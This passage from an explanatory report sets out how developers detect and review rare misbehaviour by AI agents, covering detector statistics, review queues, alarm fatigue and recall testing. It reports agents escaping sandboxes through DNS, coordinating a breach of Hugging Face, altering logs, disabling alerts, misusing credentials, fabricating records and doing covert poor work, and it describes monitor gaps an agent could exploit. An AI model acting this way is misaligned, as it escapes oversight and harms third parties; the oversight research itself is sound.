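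Filtering the traffic before grouping it helps much more. In the earlier sampling example, a score marked a million transcripts that contained 90 of the 100 severe cases. If the developer sorted only these into 10,000 groups, each would hold about 100 transcripts, and 90 similar cases could make up most of a group. But the score would have to respond to a failure nobody has described, and if the 90 cases were all of different kinds, they would still be scattered across the groups.

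The content of the summaries also affects whether similar cases are grouped together. A summary of the user's request would place the Medicare case among thousands of harmless questions about medical spending. Prompting the summarising model to describe anything the agent did that the user hadn't requested would make the case more likely to be grouped with other unauthorised actions. This prompt could cover many unknown failures, but the summary can only reflect evidence that the model detects in the transcript.

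### What users' reactions reveal

Users sometimes notice a failure that a model reading the transcript would miss. Sheahan describes a case in which ChatGPT responded to an ambiguous request by writing a spreadsheet program that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the program and complained that all their data was gone.

Sheahan's method uses reasoning models as judges, which don't need a list of failures to look for. They search past conversations, from users whose settings permit it, for places where the user's mood worsens. They then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change, and quote evidence from the conversation. Other models group and summarise the findings. The judges found some failures that users had apparently not noticed.

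Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. As a check, Sheahan compared findings for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The judges detected known differences, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone, but this confirms only that they can detect fairly common behaviour.

Sheahan also had judges rate the severity of each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe). Stronger judges agreed more closely with human experts about severity and found more real problems. GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3, which did better than o1. Misbehaviour was more common in the test than in ordinary traffic, so a judge that performed well on the test could still produce mostly false alarms in real use.

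Doubling the incidence helps very little when failures are one in a million. If worsening moods marked a tenth of the traffic, as in the earlier sampling example, those ten million transcripts would contain 20 of the 100 severe cases, or two per million. For a 95% chance of seeing a severe case, readers would need a random sample of about 1.5 million of these transcripts, instead of three million from all traffic.

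The doubling may not apply to severe cases, because Sheahan measured it across violations of every kind, including minor ones like repeatedly asking whether to continue. An agent that secretly edits its logs might leave its user satisfied, and an automated run may have no user to react. Users' reactions are better suited to finding unfamiliar failures that are fairly common and whose effects people notice. Severity ratings could also help, since a developer could read the highest-rated cases first, but only if the judge rated very rare failures correctly.

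### Patterns across transcripts

Some misbehaviour is invisible in any one transcript. An agent might try to access a locked server once a day for a month, or hundreds of agents might each contribute a small step, as in the Hugging Face incident. To find these patterns, a developer has to group records by something they share, such as the agent, the user's account, the server contacted or the file changed.

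Simple counts are a good start. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends searching transcripts for standard error messages such as "permission denied". A developer could count these errors for each server. Suppose agents normally receive two denials a day from a server, and one day they receive 12. If denials occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of 12 or more in a day is about 1.4 in a million.

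That seems like strong evidence when a developer watches one server, but a developer watching a million would expect one or two such alarms every day by chance. Real counts also vary more than this calculation assumes, because one broken password can cause denials for many agents at once. Counting denials over a month makes slow attempts easier to detect. An increase from two denials a day to three is unremarkable on one day, but over 30 days the total would be 90 instead of the expected 60, which would happen by chance only about once in 5,000 months.

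Arora also told The Indian Express that an agent may gradually gain access to more tools and systems, without any dramatic event, until it can do far more than anyone originally approved. Comparing its current permissions with those it had at the start would reveal this even if every transcript looked normal.

Coordination among agents can leave shared traces, such as unrelated runs writing to the same file, contacting the same unfamiliar address or repeating an unusual phrase. Harmless runs share many files and addresses too, so a connection is suspicious only if the runs' tasks don't explain it. The method fails when someone else holds part of the evidence. Arora points out that when agents from different companies negotiate or exchange data, no single company may be able to see the whole chain of events.

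Comparing success rates across types of task can expose covert poor work of the kind that Astra showed. Suppose an agent completes 80% of ordinary coding tasks but only 70% of safety research tasks of similar difficulty. With 1,000 tasks of each type, the gap is about five times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation, even if each failure looks like an ordinary mistake. The main difficulty is establishing that the two sets of tasks were equally hard.

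A developer can also compare whole batches of traffic with a two-sample test, which checks whether two collections plausibly come from the same distribution. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* applies such a test to a model's activations. The test needs only a reference collection without attacks, and it can identify which features of the activations differ. It detected jailbreaks better than standard two-sample tests. However, attacks by users may be easier to distinguish from normal traffic than misbehaviour by the model.

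Large batches dilute rare cases when a test compares averages. Suppose each severe case differs from the normal average by three standard deviations on some measurement. The average of n transcripts has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation for one transcript. To shift the average by three standard errors, severe cases must make up at least 1/√n of the batch, which is 10,000 cases in 100 million transcripts.

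The day's 100 cases would stand out only in a batch of fewer than 10,000 transcripts, so the developer would have to group the traffic in a way that brought them together. Grouping by server contacted could bring together the cases from a coordinated break-in, but not 100 unrelated deceptions. A test more sophisticated than comparing averages might work when the cases make up a smaller share of the batch, but scattered cases would still be hard to detect.

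### How much remains unseen?

The kinds of failure a developer has already found provide some evidence about those it has not. While working to break German ciphers in the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before. Good published it in 1953. In its version for a chosen subset of items, which *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) sets out, harmless transcripts count towards the sample size but not as types:

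estimated chance of an unseen failure type = N₁ / n,

where n is the number of transcripts examined and N₁ is the number of failure types seen exactly once.

Suppose reviewers examine a million random transcripts and find 30 types of failure, 12 of them exactly once. Dividing 12 by a million gives an estimate of the share of transcripts that contain a type of failure the reviewers haven't seen, about one in 83,000. At 100 million transcripts a day, that would be about 1,200 a day. Reviewers can't tell from the estimate how many unseen types there are or what they are.

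A transcript in the sample would show something new to someone who had seen all the others only if it contains a failure type that occurs once in the sample. The share of such transcripts is N₁/n, which is a good guide to the chance that the next transcript will contain something new.

The estimate assumes that the transcripts are independent random draws from traffic that doesn't change over time, and that reviewers recognise every failure. It also depends on how finely reviewers divide failures into types. If they decided that six of the 12 single cases belonged to types already on the list, the estimate would halve. If they treated every failure as its own type, the estimate would equal the overall failure rate.

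For severe failures alone, the estimate is very imprecise. A million random transcripts contain one severe case on average in the running example, so N₁ would usually be zero, one or two. If it were zero, the estimated chance of an unseen severe type would also be zero, even though many such types could remain. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n, which for a million transcripts means a typical error of about 780 in a million. The error is much smaller when failures are rare, but it can still be large compared with a rate of one in a million.

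A developer deciding when to stop testing therefore needs an upper bound. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, provide one that remains valid even if the developer checks it after every transcript and stops as soon as it is low enough. Their method resembles a series of bets that the chance of a new failure type is below some value u. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and after each transcript multiplies it by

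1 + λ(u − z),

where z is 1 if the transcript contains a new failure type and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet.

As long as the true chance of a new failure type is at least u, the bets don't make money on average, so the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If it does, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below u. For u = 10% and λ = 1, this takes 32 transcripts without a new failure type, and a single new type cancels the gains from about 24 transcripts. Because new types are common early in testing, Li and colleagues spread the capital across many bet sizes and starting times.

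The researchers tested the method on real sessions with coding agents, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had identified failures and a program had sorted them into 538 types. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions, each with a correct label, to bring the bound below 10%. Another version, which relied on an AI labeller and checked a random share of its decisions, needed only 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions.

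Lowering the bound to one in a million would take at least three million transcripts, even if none contained a failure. The bound also treats every failure type alike. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can't put an upper limit on the expected damage when a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited harm.

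## When do people review a case, and how fast?

Automated searches produce flagged transcripts, and someone has to decide which ones show real misbehaviour. Language models can do much of this work, but people still find things that models miss. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* summarises research on pre-release audits in which automated agents working alone missed subtle sabotage and people had to read transcripts themselves. Human review is slow and expensive, so a developer needs rules for which flags people see and what happens to the agent while a flag awaits review.

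### What a review is worth

A flag is worth a person's time if

P × H > C,

where P is the probability that the flag is a real case, H is the harm that a review could avert, and C is the cost of the review. Dividing both sides by H gives a threshold. The developer should escalate a flag to a person when P is greater than C/H.

Suppose a review costs $30 and takes 20 minutes, rather than the five assumed earlier for reading a transcript, because the reviewer must also check what the agent was allowed to do and what its commands changed. Suppose a severe case does $50,000 of damage, as before, and a prompt review prevents $20,000 of it. The threshold is then 30/20,000, or 0.15%.

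In the three-stage cascade with independent errors, 43% of flags are real cases, far above the threshold. With shared errors, fewer than 1% are real, but reviewing every flag is still worth the cost, because it would take about $300,000 a day and avert about $1.5 million of damage if reviewers recognised every real case. The single detector's flags fall below the threshold because only 0.01% are real, so each $30 review would avert about $2 of damage on average.

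H includes only the harm that a review can still avert. If an agent has already published a user's files, a reviewer can limit the spread but can't undo the leak, so a flag worth reading at once may not be worth reading the next day. A review can also avert future harm by exposing a fault that the developer can fix, so the first example of a new failure is more worth reviewing than the hundredth.

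When reviewers have more worthwhile flags than they can handle, they should start with those where review averts the most expected harm per minute. A flag with a 40% chance of being real and $1,000 at stake is worth $20 a minute if it takes 20 minutes to review. A flag with a 1% chance of being real and $1 million at stake is worth about $167 a minute even if it takes an hour, so it should come first, although it is almost certainly a false alarm.

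The developer can estimate P from the share of past flags with similar detector scores that turned out to be real. For the most severe failures, there may be no past cases, so P would be little better than a guess.

### Lower thresholds for graver cases

Developers sort flags into severity tiers because estimating the harm of each flag is impractical. OpenAI's earlier monitoring system for its internal coding agents gave each suspicious case a category and a severity level, according to IT Brief UK. A review costs about the same in every tier, so the threshold for review is lower in tiers with greater harm. The figures below are illustrative and assume a $30 review.

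| Kind of case | Harm a review averts | Review if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| False claim to have run a software check | $2 | Never |
| Deletion of a user's files | $3,000 | 1% |
| Break-in at another company | $3 million | 0.001% |

Reviewing an AI's false claims one by one is never worthwhile, even when the claims are certain to be false, but the developer can still use a sample to estimate how often they occur.

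If all the severe cases in the running example were break-ins, the threshold for break-ins would make all of the single detector's million daily flags worth reading, which would take about 42,000 full-time reviewers. A developer can instead apply the rule at each stage of a cascade, with C as the cost of the next check. A ten-cent check by a language model is worth running at a probability 300 times lower than a $30 review, and people then read only the flags the model can't clear.

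### Why queues grow

If the cascade's errors are independent, it produces 177 flags a day. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them takes 59 hours, or seven to eight people working eight-hour days. If the errors are shared, it produces about 10,000 flags a day, and reviewing them takes about 3,400 hours, or about 420 people.

A team with exactly enough hours for the work would still fall behind, because flags arrive irregularly. Reviewers have nothing to do in quiet periods and can't use that lost time when several flags arrive together. For one reviewer who takes s minutes per flag on average and is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before a review starts is

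s × ρ / (1 − ρ).

If reviews take 20 minutes on average, a flag waits an average of 20 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, three hours when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and 33 hours at 99%. These figures come from a standard result in queueing theory, which assumes that flags arrive at random and that review times vary widely around their average.

Waits are shorter when reviewers share a queue, because they can cover for one another, but waits still rise steeply as the team approaches full capacity. The following figures are for three reviewers on duty at all hours.

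| Flags a day | Share of time reviewers are busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 177 | 82% | 25 minutes |
| 200 | 93% | 78 minutes |
| 210 | 97% | Nearly 4 hours |
| 216 | 100% | Grows without limit |

A 13% increase in flags, from 177 to 200 a day, triples the average wait. A small change in a detector's false-positive rate could easily cause that increase. At 177 flags a day, a fourth reviewer on duty would cut the average wait from 25 minutes to four minutes. Filling that position around the clock would require hiring at least four more people.

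Flags from a coordinated incident arrive together, which makes the wait much longer than the times in the table. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face breach had triggered one flag, three reviewers would have needed about 78 hours to read them one at a time. Grouping flags from connected agents into one case would avoid most of this work. Reviewing the most severe flags first also keeps their wait short, if they make up a small part of the queue.

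### Pausing before anyone has looked

An agent can keep doing damage while its flag waits in a queue. A developer should pause it automatically if

P × D > (1 − P) × K,

where D is the damage that a real case would do during the wait and K is the cost of a pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

Suppose a flag has a 10% chance of being real, and a real case would do $50,000 of damage before a reviewer reached it. The expected damage from waiting is $5,000. If pausing a conversation wastes $5 of an innocent user's time, the developer should pause it immediately. If pausing a training run leaves $100,000 of computing time unused, the expected cost of a needless pause is $90,000, and waiting for the reviewer is better unless a real case would do more than $900,000 of damage.

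A pause can also do damage. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so K depends on what the agent is doing at the time.

For long-running sessions, OpenAI built a monitor that follows an agent's whole course of action and can pause the session and alert the user. The user can resume the work if the alarm was false. Users can judge this well because they know what they asked for, but after many false alarms they will probably dismiss new ones without much thought.

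### How OpenAI alerts its staff

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets a rule for alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing when in doubt is sensible when a breach would do far more harm than an interruption.

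By late October, top-priority alerts usually reached OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, according to Diario TI. Only alerts about frontier training can page someone at any hour. For most other traffic, paging is limited to working hours, and it is off for internal use of Codex. OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from running round-the-clock paging everywhere.

In the running example, detectors raise a hundred false alarms a day, or one every 14 minutes, day and night. To page someone falsely only once a week, they would need a false-positive rate of one in 700 million transcripts. A workload of 100,000 runs a day could meet the same target with a rate of one in 700,000, so paging is much easier to sustain for a single workload.

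If reviewers are paged only during working hours, an alert at six on a Friday evening would wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the alert came just over 30 hours before the breach, so with the same delay reviewers would have seen it too late to prevent it.

Automatic pauses can cover some of these gaps in human review. NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts already pause the affected workload during an investigation. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would work even if the reviewer was asleep or busy, but it would also interrupt legitimate work whenever nobody dismissed a false alarm in time.

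The 15 minutes begin with the monitor's first alert, which may come some time after the misbehaviour. OpenAI is moving towards checks every 30 minutes, but even then an agent could act for about 45 minutes before a person heard about it. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, tested the earlier system, which OpenAI used until 21 July. They found that it ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone its review indefinitely.

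An alert can also fail to arrive. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent thought this included monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. Developers can reduce this risk by sending alerts through a channel that agents can't change.

The Anthropic and Google DeepMind cascades don't need a paging schedule, because software alone decides each request and wrongly refusing one usually does little harm. Anthropic's human investigators examine patterns across accounts, such as the coordinated keyword requests that Clio revealed, but that work is less urgent than stopping an agent during a break-in.

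### The DNS case

A real escape on 20 September 2026 tested OpenAI's expanded system. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, a model in training had to find information about the writer of a blog post, using an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it looked for a way out of its sandbox. It found one through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up the network addresses of websites, and used DNS requests to send questions to a public chatbot. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions.

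Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person started reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it themselves. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

Detecting the breach and starting human review therefore took only about a tenth of the time the run continued afterwards. If the August rule applied to this alert, staff should have paused the run after 30 minutes unless they had shown the alert to be false. Clearly deciding who had to act would have helped more than faster detection.

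OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ITHome. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved. Responding to a genuine alert can therefore disrupt far more work than reviewing it, which may make staff hesitate.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a service that can cut off a research job's access to AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, each job receives an identifier, which the software that runs the models checks with Control Room before answering a request. Once a monitor or a person orders a stop, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, attributes the delay to a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that helps the system handle many requests. If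 Control Room fails, the software refuses every request.

The 35 seconds start only when the order arrives. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that someone or something must still decide to intervene, and that OpenAI has not disclosed how many false alerts have led to interventions. In the DNS case, Control Room would have saved little time unless the monitor had sent the order itself. The rest of a job's code can also keep running after the job loses access to the model, so a program that an agent had already started might continue.

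During training, a model that loses reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct. So when a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI keeps the sample in training and leaves its reward unchanged. It uses the flags to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the whole run.

### People miss what they rarely see

Fast review helps only if the reviewer recognises the case. OpenAI's staff received a correct alert about the Hugging Face agents on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to miss a real case when real cases are rare.

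Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This increase in misses as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect. In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that people could distinguish targets from other objects equally well when targets were rare, but required more evidence before reporting one.

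Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Some of the laboratory effect may come from haste. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that volunteers rarely missed rare targets if they could correct their last answer, which suggests that they had often pressed the wrong key out of habit. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that in harder searches, people still missed many targets even when they could correct themselves. Pressing the wrong key probably doesn't explain the radiologists' errors either.

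Reading a transcript is different from searching an image, so the same percentages may not apply. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) studied a closer task, handling e-mail that included some attacks. Participants detected a smaller share of the attacks when these made up 1% of messages than when they made up 20%.

If transcript reviewers missed cases at the rates in the 2005 experiment, false alarms would make them miss more severe cases as well as take up their time. With 177 flags a day, nearly half of them correct, reviewers would confirm about 72 of the 77 severe cases. With 10,000 flags, fewer than 1% of them correct, they would confirm about 54.

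Frequent false alarms can also make people stop responding, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. In a 2014 study, Drew and colleagues counted more than 2.5 million alarms in one month from the monitors on 77 intensive-care beds. Of the roughly 12,700 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were correct. Reviewers who treated the cascade's flags this way would ignore more than half of them, including many real cases.

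### Practice cases and second readers

To keep reviewers alert, a developer can add known examples of misbehaviour, called seeded cases, to their queues. This can make real cases seem less rare. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Seeded cases can also be used to measure how many cases reviewers miss.

Adding seeded cases takes a lot of review time if the queue is long. To raise the share of real or seeded cases among 10,000 flags from below 1% to 10%, the developer would have to add about 1,030 seeded cases and about 345 hours of review a day. At the error rates in the 2005 experiment, reviewers would then confirm about 65 severe cases instead of 54. Short training sessions may take less time. In the 2007 experiments, brief periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards.

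Seeded cases have to look real, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes instead of the misbehaviour. Reviewers may also mistake a real incident for a drill. Telling them right after each decision whether the case was seeded reduces that confusion, but until then they should treat every flag as real.

A second reader catches some of the cases the first one misses. If two readers each miss 30% of cases independently, both miss only 9%. But readers, like detectors, make some of the same errors, and a second reader who knows that a colleague has cleared a transcript may be inclined to agree.

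The second reader can review only the flags that the first reviewers dismissed. Suppose the first reviewers confirm 72 of the 177 flags and dismiss 105, including five severe cases. Rereading the dismissed flags takes 35 hours, compared with 59 for all 177. But only about 5% of the dismissed flags are real, so the second reader is more prone to the low-prevalence effect than the first. At the error rates in the 2005 experiment, the second reader would find about four of the five missed cases. It would make sense to start with dismissed flags in the most serious tier, where a missed case does the most damage.

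### Traffic that people may not read

A developer may have promised its customers that its staff won't read their conversations. OpenAI runs a version of its internal monitoring system on outside customers' tool use with models that cross its critical cybersecurity threshold. Unlike the internal system, this version doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers. Where the feature is available, it pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent automatically to their security teams.

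This monitoring doesn't cover every programming interface that outside software can use to reach the models. Diario TI reports that it covers requests with tools sent through the Responses API, but not those sent through Chat Completions.

OpenAI honours zero-retention agreements, which restrict it from keeping customers' data after processing and can limit how much context a monitor has. If an agent is denied access one day and searches for passwords the next, a monitor without the first day's record can't connect the two. A reviewer who responds 15 minutes after an alert may have no transcript to read, and the developer can't search old traffic when it builds a better detector. For this traffic, any decision to pause usually has to be automatic and immediate.

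Customers' own security teams know what their agents were allowed to do, so they may judge an alert better than the developer's staff. But each team sees only its own alerts, so if the same failure occurred once at each of 50 companies, every team might dismiss it as an isolated fault. Customers could tell the developer only whether each alert was real, without sharing the transcript. The developer could then estimate the precision of its alerts, if the customers who replied were typical.

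## How is a detector tested when real cases are scarce?

A developer learns a detector's precision when reviewers or customers judge its flags. Recall also depends on the cases the detector missed, which are scattered among unflagged transcripts that nobody has labelled.

One way to look for missed cases is a random audit, in which people review a sample of the transcripts that no detector flagged. In the running example, the three-stage cascade catches 77 of the day's 100 severe cases and leaves 23 among nearly 100 million unflagged transcripts. The table applies the rule of three to audits of one day's unflagged traffic.

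| Unflagged transcripts read | Missed cases found, on average | Upper bound on missed cases if none is found | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 3,000 | 2.5% |
| 1 million | 0.2 | 300 | 20% |
| 10 million | 2.3 | 30 | 72% |

Even if reviewers read a million transcripts and found nothing, the cascade might still be missing four cases in five.

A developer also cannot measure recall on the real cases that its detectors have already found. If an old monitor found 200 cases and a new one catches 198 of them, the 99% recall applies only to cases the old monitor could detect. Developers therefore need test cases from other sources, each of which has its own bias.

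### Seeded cases

A developer can place seeded cases in the traffic as well as in reviewers' queues. A detector with recall r catches all of n independent seeded cases with probability rⁿ. If it does catch them all, setting rⁿ to 0.05, as in the rule of three, gives the 95% lower bound on its recall:

r = 0.05^(1/n).

If a detector catches all 50 of 50 seeded cases, the lower bound on its recall is 94%. In the running example, a detector with 94% recall would miss six severe cases a day. Raising the bound to 99% takes about 300 seeded cases without a miss, and 99.9% takes about 3,000. If the detector misses five of 50, its measured recall is 90% and the lower bound is about 80%.

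The bound is weaker for each kind of misbehaviour considered separately. If the 50 cases include ten of each of five kinds, a detector that catches all ten of one kind could still have a true recall as low as 74% for that kind.

The bound also applies only to cases like the seeded ones. Suppose a detector catches 98% of break-ins but only 40% of covert poor work. If 90% of the seeded cases are break-ins and the rest are covert poor work, its measured recall will be about 92%. If real cases are split evenly between the two, its true recall is 69%. Adding more seeded cases in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 92%.

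What a test covers also depends on where the developer inserts the cases. Giving a finished transcript directly to a monitor tests only whether the monitor detects the misbehaviour. Staging an agent run in the live system also tests whether the transcript reaches the monitor, whether the alert reaches a person, and whether that person recognises the misbehaviour.

METR and Redwood Research found gaps of this kind when they tested OpenAI's earlier monitoring system for three weeks in July and August. About 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have escaped review between May and July, because the system skipped the points where an agent summarised its earlier work. The software sending a request could also switch off monitoring for new agents through either of two settings. With a gap of 10%, a monitor that caught every case in the transcripts it received would have missed about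 a tenth of real cases, if these were spread evenly across the traffic.

Diario TI reports that the exercise was a pilot, that OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published summary, and that the testers did not assess later changes. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one.

Activation probes are harder to test with seeded cases because a transcript written by a person has no activations. The developer can have the model read the transcript, but the model's activations may differ from those it would produce if it were misbehaving itself.

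The developer must also keep a list of its seeded cases and remove them from its incident counts. If it left in 50 seeded cases on a day with 100 real severe cases, the apparent incidence would rise by half.

### Synthetic transcripts and simulated attacks

Writing seeded cases by hand is slow, so developers have language models write synthetic transcripts. A model can produce thousands quickly, but many will be variations on the same few ideas. Suppose a test has 1,000 transcripts based on 20 scenarios, and a detector either catches or misses every version of a scenario. The test is then only as informative as 20 independent cases. A perfect score gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 86% on the detection rate, rather than the 99.7% that 1,000 independent cases would give.

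Synthetic transcripts can contain signs that they are artificial, such as a file system with only three files. If a monitor learns to associate those signs with misbehaviour, its measured recall will be too high. OpenAI warns that more capable models are better at spotting synthetic data and inconsistent tool responses, so newer models may recognise that a test is artificial even if older models did not.

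It can be hard to predict how test results will differ from behaviour in real use. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is measuring, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of what one might expect from models that suspect they are being tested. Models that scored better in the test still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it did not accurately measure how often each one misbehaved. The study did not test monitors, but synthetic cases may likewise be better for choosing between two monitors than for measuring either one's recall.

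In a simulated attack, people or AI agents try to make a model misbehave, or try to get misbehaviour past its monitors. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to do this. An auditor changes a task or its environment, observes the model's response, and adjusts its next attempt. Audited models have used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and invented replacement records without telling the user. The audit transcripts contain a model's own actions and reasoning, so they should resemble real misbehaviour more closely than transcripts written to order. OpenAI uses them to test whether its safeguards would detect the failures.

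The share of simulated attacks that a monitor catches can be a poor estimate of its recall on real cases. Attackers who know how the monitor works may produce cases that are harder to catch than accidental failures, which would make the estimate too low for those failures. If the model is better at hiding misbehaviour than the attackers are, the estimate will be too high for deliberate concealment. Readers can't calculate a catch rate from a report that describes only successful evasions, because they don't know how many attempts the monitor caught.

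### Recorded incidents

Recorded incidents are real cases, but there are few of them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. The writer's own tally is more than 80. If a monitor caught all 30, the lower bound on its detection rate would be 90%. If it caught all 80, the lower bound would be 96%.

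Both bounds assume that the recorded incidents are typical, but an incident is recorded only if somebody notices it. According to TechRadar, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and the incident went undetected for 72 days. Incidents that are even harder to notice may never enter the test set.

Tests built from past incidents also lag behind new kinds of failure. OpenAI built new tests after its long-running model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. A later model can pass these new tests and still fail in a way that nobody has recorded.

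### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's most prominent monitoring test uses the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), during internal cybersecurity evaluations its models circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The main model involved was an internal research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

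The agents improvised a message board in Artifactory, a system for storing software packages. According to METR's August report, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The attackers ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials there. They also reached systems belonging to others, including a customer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs, according to Axios.

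Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter article, says the agents inferred that the site probably hosted the answers to ExploitGym, the evaluation they were taking. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

There were other warnings besides the alert of 27 June. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw models reach the open internet from their sandbox. OpenAI's technical report says that agents compromised Artifactory in early July and caused an outage. The agents later used a different, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to leave their sandbox.

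In thezvi's provisional timeline (*More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*), the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source between 18 and 20 July.

Sources disagree about why OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running in the evaluations where the incident began. The newsletter says that OpenAI had disabled its usual monitoring. The journalist Harry Booth, quoted by thezvi, says that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. Either way, the monitors' accuracy made no difference because they never received the transcripts.

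### What the replay can show

In OpenAI's replay, the expanded monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. The records therefore contained enough evidence for the new monitors to raise an alarm. The replay also suggests that running such monitors during the evaluations would have given staff time to intervene, since staff took about two and a half hours to stop a run in the DNS case. However, the alert of 27 June shows that they might not have decided to act.

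The replay provides very little evidence about recall. By the formula for seeded cases, one success in one attempt gives a 95% lower bound of 5% on recall. Even that bound assumes a fair test, and a replay of a known incident is not one. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

The size of the attack also made it easier to detect. A monitor with only a 1 in 230 chance of catching each agent, independent of the others, would still have a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 700 agents. The same monitor would almost certainly miss an agent working alone. The real monitors were probably better, since fewer agents may have been active in the first 30 minutes, but the replay can't show how much better.

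Replaying one incident can't measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged every transcript would have raised the alert even sooner. To judge whether staff would have noticed the alert among the others, OpenAI would need to run the same monitors on ordinary traffic from the same days and count the alerts. The replay's result also depends on how complete the records are, and some agents tried to alter their logs.

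The September DNS escape, which the monitors flagged within 15 minutes, was a more realistic test because nobody knew about it in advance. But a developer can't calculate recall from only the incidents its monitors flagged, because they might have missed similar escapes that are still unknown.

A fairer replay would use incidents that the people building the monitors had never seen. The developer could freeze a version of its monitors and test it on incidents discovered later by other means, or let outsiders choose the cases. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitoring, such as that monitors cover every internal use of the models or that they would detect a rogue deployment inside the company. The Hugging Face incident would have disproved the first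 claim without any measurement of recall.

### Comparing independent sources

A developer can also estimate how many cases it missed by comparing two independent searches of the same traffic. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish.

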